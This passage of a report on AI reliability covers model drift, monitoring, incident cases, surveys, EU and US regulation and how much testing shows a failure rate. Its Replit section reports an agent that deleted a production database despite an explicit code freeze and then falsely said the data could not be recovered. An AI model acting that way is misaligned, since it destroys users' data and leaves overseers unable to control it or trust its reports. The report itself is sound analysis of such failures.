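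Christopher Duckworth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on emergency department visits from before the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which patients would need admission to hospital. Its discrimination score was 0.856 on other visits from before the pandemic and 0.826 on visits during it. This means the model ranked about a fifth more pairs of patients in the wrong order during the pandemic.

The practical effect can be much larger than the change in such a score. In a second study, Wong and colleagues counted the Epic model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks around their first COVID-19 cases. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations, yet the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Many of those patients were very ill, so the study doesn't show how many alerts were wrong, but nurses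 had to deal with all of them. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

Drift is also hard to measure once staff act on a model's advice. If an alert prompts a nurse to call a doctor, and early antibiotics stop the infection, the patient never develops sepsis and the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. More effective warnings may therefore make the model look less accurate. A hospital can avoid this problem by hiding some patients' scores from staff, but those patients then miss warnings that might have helped them.

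### What lets a system improve after launch

Waymo found the cause of the first school-bus failures within weeks of the first known case, but hospitals used Epic's model for years before a large outside study measured how many cases it missed. The table shows the conditions behind that difference, alongside the conditions for a typical chatbot or agent that a business builds on another company's language model.

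| | Waymo's taxis | Epic's original sepsis model | Typical language-model deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see failures | The operator, from sensor recordings | Each hospital, in its own records | The user, who may not notice |
| When the right answer is known | Often within seconds | Days later, and doctors may disagree | Often never |
| Who can repair the system | The operator, for every car at once | Epic, with each hospital choosing its settings | Mostly the model's developer, not the business |
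| What enforces the scope | Maps and weather controls | A fixed set of inputs | Mainly written instructions |
| Comparison with people | Police crash records | Seldom available | Seldom available |

The second row is probably the most important. Waymo's engineers can replay a recording and see that the bus had its stop arm out. A company whose chatbot answers questions about pensions has millions of conversations on file, but it doesn't know which answers were wrong unless someone who understands pensions reads them, and collecting more conversations doesn't change that. Customer complaints can't replace this review, because people only complain about mistakes they notice, and a confident wrong answer is easy to miss.

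Businesses also have little control over the model. When a developer releases a new version, it may be better on average but worse at a particular task, as happened with Waymo's August update. Waymo could trace that fault to a change it had made. A shop whose refund agent starts to misread one kind of receipt can rewrite the agent's instructions or ask to return to the old model, though the developer may eventually stop offering it.

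Some language-model systems are easier to monitor. Penda Health's assistant checks only one kind of document, and physicians can review a sample of the records. A refund agent's payments are recorded in a database, so the shop can have staff recheck 200 randomly chosen refunds each month, including ones that nobody complained about. If the error rate rose from 2% in March to 6% in April, after a change of model, the shop would have good reason to return to the old model or send more refunds to its staff.

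## Incident reports and surveys

Most organisations that use AI publish no monitoring data, so outsiders learn of a failure only when a customer, a journalist or a court exposes it. Incident reports often preserve the exact words or commands that a system produced, which makes them good evidence of how a failure happened. But they don't include the total number of times the system was used, so a published wrong answer could come from a system that errs once in ten answers or once in a million. Failures are also more likely to be reported when they are costly, embarrassing or easy to prove.

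### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners look up the city's rules. In its announcement, the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to the local newsroom THE CITY (2024).

THE CITY and another newsroom, The Markup, tested the chatbot in 2024. It told businesses they could take a cut of their employees' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal housing subsidy, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city had built it to answer ordinary questions like these. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes the wrong answers as confident. Besides low accuracy, then, the main problem was poor predictability, because a shopkeeper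 could not tell from an answer whether it was safe to follow.

The city kept the chatbot running and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. It also improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would accept. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quotes a city spokesperson as saying that the site encouraged users to double-check responses against the links provided. A business owner who follows that advice has to read the official page anyway, so the chatbot is little more than a search engine.

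In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, gives an unusually complete account of a single chatbot error. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the page it linked to said the policy did not cover completed trips.

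Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction six days after the conversation. Air Canada refused to pay it, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal mentioned no warning like New York's in its ruling, so it is unclear whether such a warning would have protected the airline.

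The case is weak evidence about language models, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have displayed a badly written prepared answer. In that case it would have misled every customer who asked the same question, and Air Canada could have fixed the error by editing one paragraph. A language model might have answered the next customer correctly. One conversation is not enough to tell whether an error is consistent or occasional. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

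### The Replit agent

Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

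The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it manually (Fortune, 2025). The agent had broken an explicit rule, caused serious harm and misreported the damage. If Lemkin had believed it, the data could have been lost permanently.

SaaStr traces the deletion to how Replit had set up the software. Test data and live data shared one database, and the agent had permission to change it. After some of its queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

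All of Lemkin's warnings were instructions in the language model's input. Such instructions make a forbidden action less likely but do not block it. A database permission is enforceable because the database software rejects a forbidden command no matter what the model writes. Rabanser and colleagues mention a similar failure by OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

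Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for testing and live data, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy.

If the agent deletes a table from the test database, publishing the app can still delete that table from the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the owner test them on a copy. The last safeguard is the owner's approval, which the owner may give without reading the warning.

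### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the largest public collection of a single kind of AI failure. His database lists court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in a party's filings, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

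One example from 2026 is *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. A lawyer used a generative AI tool to revise a brief and did not check the citations. In January the other side told the court that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal principles. The lawyer filed a correction the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The firm had trained over 200 staff and had written rules on AI, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, but the court did not penalise the firm.

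The cases in that brief were real, so someone had to read the decisions to find the errors; looking up the case names would not have exposed them. Specialised legal software does not remove this work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search for documents before answering. Those products have probably improved since, but in April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with false material from a lawyer who had used one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

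Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and so benefits when lawyers worry about citations, analysed the database in October. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Among lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

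Some courts have gone further than fines. One federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A judge in New York ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had discovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). One US state now requires lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. These measures make a person responsible for checking the software's output but do not change the software itself.

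### Whether false citations are becoming rarer

The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Губайловский writes in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* (*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*) that Stanford University researchers found the newest models almost never invent references.

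The decline may be smaller than it looks, because cases reach the database late. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But at the end of 2025 the database contained only 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin has therefore added more than 200 older cases since then, and the figures for recent quarters will probably grow too. A fall in invented cases could also hide a rise in errors like those in *Leiske v. Kidd*, which are harder to notice.

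The database cannot provide an error rate because it includes only false citations that somebody noticed and a court discussed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can check whether each reference exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. That is about one in 755 of all the references examined, and the share for 2025 alone must be higher, since the sample also includes earlier years. This rate covers published references, after authors and editors have had a chance to remove false ones, so it does not show how often a model invents a reference when asked for one.

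### What users report

Surveys cover people whose problems never reach a court or a newspaper, but they record perceptions, and a few memorable failures may make a system seem worse than it is.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews with 80,508 users of its Claude models in 159 countries. Anthropic invited everyone with an account to take part during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude sorted the answers into categories.

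Unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%). The interviewer had asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against the person's hopes or values, and one person could mention several worries. Because the question was about possible developments, the 26.7% does not measure the share of users who had experienced an error.

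In a separate analysis of the whole interviews, 37% included complaints that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions. Of the people who complained, 79% had seen this happen themselves, or about 29% of all participants. Nearly half of lawyers had seen it, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. People who depend heavily on AI have more opportunities to experience both.

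Anthropic sells Claude, and the participants were people who had found it useful enough to keep using. The sample left out anyone who had given up on AI because of its mistakes, which probably lowers the figures for unreliability. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns.

### How companies make agents dependable enough to use

Developers see more failures than users do, including those they fix before launch. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in regular use or in pilot projects. They also interviewed 20 teams. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

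| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether outputs are right | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| Agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
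| Team has no set of test tasks with expected answers | 75% | 20 interviews |

When asked about their top priority in development, 38% of respondents chose a category that combined reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

The interviewed teams described how they limit the damage an unreliable agent can do. One agent investigates software faults but can only write reports for engineers, who make any changes themselves. Another helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It always checks the patient's coverage, then the medical need, then the risks, and can decide how to proceed only within each step. Several teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is nearby. One team kept an old model running beside its replacement because new models can break an agent that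 developers have tuned to the old one.

These figures are imprecise. With 60 answers, the true share of agents limited to ten steps could be anywhere from about 56% to 80% through chance alone. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and some teams may have allowed longer runs since then with newer models. Some teams also set limits to get faster responses, so reliability was not the only reason for them. The sample also leaves out agents that proved too unreliable to deploy.

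Even so, the survey and the incidents show the same response to unreliability, which is to narrow the task, shorten the run or add a person instead of waiting for a more reliable model. New York apparently restricted the questions its chatbot would accept, Replit stopped its agent from changing live data, and Waymo kept its cars off roads that might flood. Courts insist that a lawyer check every citation. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some of an agent's capability to keep control of it.

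Rabanser and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a person will review the output. A coding assistant that occasionally suggests a bad variable name is only annoying, because a programmer reads the suggestion. They suggest setting a minimum reliability that agents working unattended must reach before release.

Short runs make sense because errors accumulate over a long task. A person who checks every ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it, though a hundred-step task then needs ten checks.

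## What regulators require of a system with a declared purpose

Limits such as stopping an agent after ten steps are usually voluntary, but regulators add duties where failures could seriously hurt people. These duties depend largely on the purpose the company declares for its system. Most of the rules require evidence that the system works for that purpose, but few specify how reliable it must be.

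### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an independent assessment under other EU laws.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk, but not software that schedules appointments or estimates recovery times to help manage beds. A hospital could use the same language model for all three.

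The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes it hard for providers to avoid the duties attached to high-risk systems with a disclaimer. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final.

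Having a person approve each output doesn't change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An assistant that suggests an urgency level for a nurse to confirm has the same purpose as one that sets the level itself.

AI in a regulated product can count as a safety component because of what its failure could cause, even if its purpose is not safety. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Failures include both wrong outputs and gradual loss of performance.

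Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse using a triage assistant designed for adults on a 15-year-old. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the definition of misuse for relying on an intended purpose without explaining whose intention counts. This criticism seems too harsh, since the act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. It is harder to tell which kinds of misuse a provider should have foreseen.

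### What the act requires about reliability

The act's main duties on reliability are in Articles 9 to 15. Each leaves an important decision to the provider.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | The thresholds |
| 10 | Use data that represent the intended purpose well enough | How many hospitals or patients that takes |
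| 13 and 15 | State the system's accuracy in its instructions | Which measure of accuracy to use |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and make them aware of automation bias | What share of errors they must catch |
| 15 | Achieve "appropriate" accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life | What level is appropriate |

Article 15 also requires systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. This may not require consistency between repeated runs. A triage assistant that rates 90% of patients correctly every month could arguably comply even if it sometimes gives the same patient different ratings. Another paragraph of the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies but doesn't define a test for this. The article doesn't mention calibration or abstention.

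A provider can also comply with the human oversight requirement in Article 14 without measuring how many errors reviewers catch, even though trials have found that reviewers often accept wrong advice.

The act contains no numerical targets, partly because it covers such different systems. An error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts job applications could be deadly in an emergency department. The act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

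These standards are late, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives as the main reason the EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

Even finished standards might not specify acceptable error rates. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help providers measure accuracy in comparable ways but would not establish how much accuracy is enough.

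A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### When software counts as a medical device

In both the US and the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sets of rules. US law exempts software for administration, healthy living, patient records and data transfer, and some software that gives limited support for clinical decisions.

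A general-purpose chatbot can therefore fall outside the device rules even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because its maker offers it for general use and warns users not to treat its answers as medical advice. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots. Ong and colleagues describe these chatbots' status under EU device law as unclear unless they have a clear medical purpose.

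A disclaimer is less useful to a company that advertises its chatbot for diagnosis. Ong and colleagues note that developers have nevertheless released, without approval, public applications that meet the US and EU definitions of a medical device.

Oddly, a company that makes a narrow medical claim has to produce evidence for it, but could offer answers to the same questions without evidence if it made no medical claim. The rule discourages companies from making medical claims they can't support, but it doesn't stop patients from relying on the answers.

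### Whether the FDA has authorised generative AI

In September 2026, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none based on generative AI. Yet three months earlier, the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with language models that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

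The difference may be due to which part of UpDoc's software the FDA reviewed. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, identified a December 2025 clearance in the public record for an UpDoc product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Innolitics couldn't confirm that this was the product in the announcement.

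That product probably works as follows:

1. The clinician sets the patient's glucose targets, dosing rules and safety limits.
2. A conversational program asks the patient about glucose readings, meals and symptoms.
3. The program turns the answers into structured data.
4. Conventional software calculates the dose from the clinician's rules.
5. The program tells the patient the result, or refers the case to the clinician if it falls outside the rules.

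If this is right, a language model never chooses the dose. It could still cause harm by recording a glucose reading of 180 as 80, but a company can test for that kind of error much more easily than it can test open-ended medical advice. The FDA's public documents don't mention a language model in the product, so the clearance is weak evidence that the agency has accepted generative AI for clinical decisions.

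A few generative products have reached patients through the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Developers may want to retrain an AI system several times a year, so the FDA accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

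According to Innolitics, UpDoc's plan allows only changes that do not alter the dosing logic or the core clinical decisions.

These plans work best when the manufacturer controls the model. A company that builds on another developer's language model may not know what the next version will change. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

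The same discussion paper, from August 2026, would rate the risk of generative AI on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing a person's actions, to acting with supervision or alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

The FDA recognises that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. It is considering a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes the assessment as benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

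None of this is policy yet. The paper contains 26 questions for the public and does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to produce its main guidance.

### The triage assistant in Europe

Suppose a company builds the hospital triage assistant on another developer's language model and wants to sell it in the EU.

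The company's first step is to describe the assistant's purpose. Judging how ill patients are is probably a clinical assessment, which would make the assistant a medical device. The description must be clear, but the company doesn't yet need evidence that the assistant is reliable. If the assistant prioritised patients without any clinical assessment, it would still be high-risk under Annex III, but the company could normally assess its own compliance.

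The next step is to determine the risk class. EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do, not on how often the software makes mistakes. A wrong urgency level could be fatal, so the assistant would likely be classed above IIa. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must then examine the device. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says that devices in roughly class IIa and above are also high-risk under the AI Act.

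The company then has to supply clinical evidence that the assistant performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For the highest class, this evidence usually includes a clinical investigation with patients. EU device law also requires software to have "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". This is closer to a consistency requirement than anything in Article 15. Language models could have difficulty meeting it because their answers can vary even when the input doesn't. But the law doesn't set a maximum error rate or a number of repeated runs, and it doesn't generally require a trial comparing nurses who use the assistant with nurses who don't.

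From August 2028, the company must also meet the AI Act's requirements. It must test the assistant against thresholds it has chosen, declare its accuracy, and design it for human oversight. It can file this evidence with the device documents. It doesn't have to report how often the assistant changes its rating when a nurse rewords the notes, though a careful assessor might ask for that figure.

After the launch, the company must monitor the assistant and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to publish a failure rate, so another hospital may have no way to learn how the assistant performs in daily use.

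The EU may simplify this process. The July 2026 amendment lets the Commission remove AI Act duties that duplicate device law. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main set of rules for medical AI.

### The triage assistant in the United States

In the US, the FDA would probably treat the assistant as a device, even if the company argued that it was exempt because it only supports clinical decisions. The exemption requires that health professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A nurse with 20 seconds to approve a rating can hardly do that. High accuracy would not make the assistant exempt, because the exemption depends on how the assistant is used.

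The evidence required then depends on the route to market. In the 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which doesn't always take a clinical study. In December, the FDA cleared UpDoc's product without clinical testing by comparing it with an existing insulin-dosing program.

Ong and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device differs slightly from the last until the newest one has little in common with the device regulators first examined closely. A long chain of clearances is then poor evidence that the newest device is reliable.

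A triage assistant based on a language model may have no suitable existing device to be compared with, so it might need the *De Novo* route, which is for new types of device. Innolitics considers triage without fixed escalation rules a higher-risk use that may need more clinical evidence. The FDA would expect performance tests and probably clinical evidence, but it has not published a required accuracy, consistency or number of patients for such a device.

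The company remains responsible for the finished assistant even though it didn't build the language model. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, so the company would still have to prove that its own assistant was safe and effective.

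Once the assistant is on sale, the company must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. If a nurse corrects a wrong rating, the error may never appear in those reports.

### Cars, aircraft and banks

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

Approval of an automated vehicle is limited to its operational design domain. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to define this domain and show that the vehicle can recognise its limits and respond safely. The rules also give an indicative safety target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria using crash data and the performance of careful human drivers.

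US federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, with recalls if a safety defect appears. California also requires a permit, for which the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain and certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside it. This is a stronger limit than a sentence in a chatbot's terms of service, though Waymo's flood recall shows that a car can still enter conditions it should avoid.

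Aviation has the strictest numerical targets. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than about once in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause one, however unlikely it is. Less serious failures have looser targets:

| Effect of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
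| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

These limits work well for parts that wear out, because engineers can estimate how often a pump or sensor fails. But a software design error causes a failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur. Aviation regulators therefore require developers to follow a strict process instead of asking for a failure probability for each program. Under this process, every piece of code must trace back to a written requirement and have matching tests.

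A trained model doesn't fit this process, because nobody writes a separate requirement for each of its weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been developing guidance for machine learning since 2021. Its 2024 concept paper requires developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that the training data cover them. The paper covers models that stop learning before they enter service, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

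Banks use models to set credit limits and estimate losses. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on such models, SR 11-7, set a pattern that many regulators followed. Under the guidance, risk comes from errors in a model or from using a sound model for the wrong purpose. It calls for development to begin with a clear statement of purpose and for people who did not build the model to check it.

Under its principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, the Bank of England similarly expects large banks to list their models, rank them by risk, monitor their performance and have them independently validated. Neither document sets a general error rate. Banks have an advantage over hospitals because they eventually find out which borrowers repaid and can compare this with the model's predictions.

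### Can general-purpose models be regulated by purpose?

These rules work best when a system has one main job. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) points out that the concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and is an awkward fit for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. A toaster's manufacturer knows what customers will do with it, but the developer of a language model can't list all its uses.

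Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should still focus on how a model is used. Writing children's stories, drafting contracts and screening job applicants carry different risks, even when the same model does all three. Rules for the model itself can't account for these differences, so they tend to rely on easily measured properties, such as the amount of computing used in training. A computing threshold can exempt a small model used to spread misinformation and cover a large one used to simulate the climate.

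Companies can also design around technical rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU restrictions on genetically modified crops, which targeted a particular method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky.

Critics of regulation by purpose have a good argument that it can place responsibility on a company poorly placed to carry it. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot to filter job applications and an employer does it anyway. The employer could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it, which one lawyer calls a "massive time bomb". It would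 then need evidence about a model it didn't train and can't inspect.

Regulation by purpose also has little effect on dangers that no company would declare as a purpose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Checking a model before release may be the only chance to prevent this. Wang and colleagues accept technical rules for models if rules about uses are impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. They also think that model developers should share responsibility, because a few of them control systems that many other companies depend on.

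The EU combines the two approaches. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Neither duty requires a model to be reliable at triage or any other particular job.

On reliability, Wang and colleagues have the better argument. An error rate is meaningful only for a specific task, group of users and set of conditions, so a regulator can't certify a language model as reliable in general. But the company that must prove reliability often doesn't control the model. A supplier could test its triage assistant on 5,000 patients in March, then have to repeat much of the work in June because the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

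## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough

Even if all 5,000 patients in the supplier's test get the right urgency level, the assistant could still make mistakes. A system that errs on average once in 10,000 cases would pass this test about 61% of the time. The lowest failure rate that an error-free test can establish depends mainly on the number of cases.

### The rule of three

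Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians look for the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

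p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n test cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3/n or higher would pass this test at most 5% of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For the supplier, 5,000 cases without an error mean an error rate below about 1 in 1,700, with the same confidence.

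A single failure raises the number of cases needed. The tester now has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n, so a target of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

| Target failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
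| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The tester should choose the number of cases in advance. Someone who plans 3,000 cases and extends the test to 4,700 only if a failure turns up gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

A system that meets the target can still fail the test. One that makes an error in 1 of every 2,000 cases on average, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. For a 90% chance of passing, a system would need an error rate of about 1 in 28,500.

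Someone also has to establish the right answer for every case. If two doctors each spend five minutes on a patient's notes, 3,000 cases take 500 hours of their combined time and 300,000 take 50,000 hours.

### A billion hours and 275 million miles

The same rule applies to failures per hour or per mile. To show that an aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or 10,000 aircraft about 34 years.

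Computer scientists made this argument about ordinary software long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish failure rates this low. They also rejected a popular workaround in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system picks an output by vote. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as confirming the failure rate directly.

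The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's taxis have now covered almost that distance, but with many versions of the software.

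### When the test cases differ from later use

The rule applies only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. A supplier that tests an adult triage assistant on tidy historical records can get 3,000 results without a failure and still know little about how the assistant performs for patients whose notes are incomplete.

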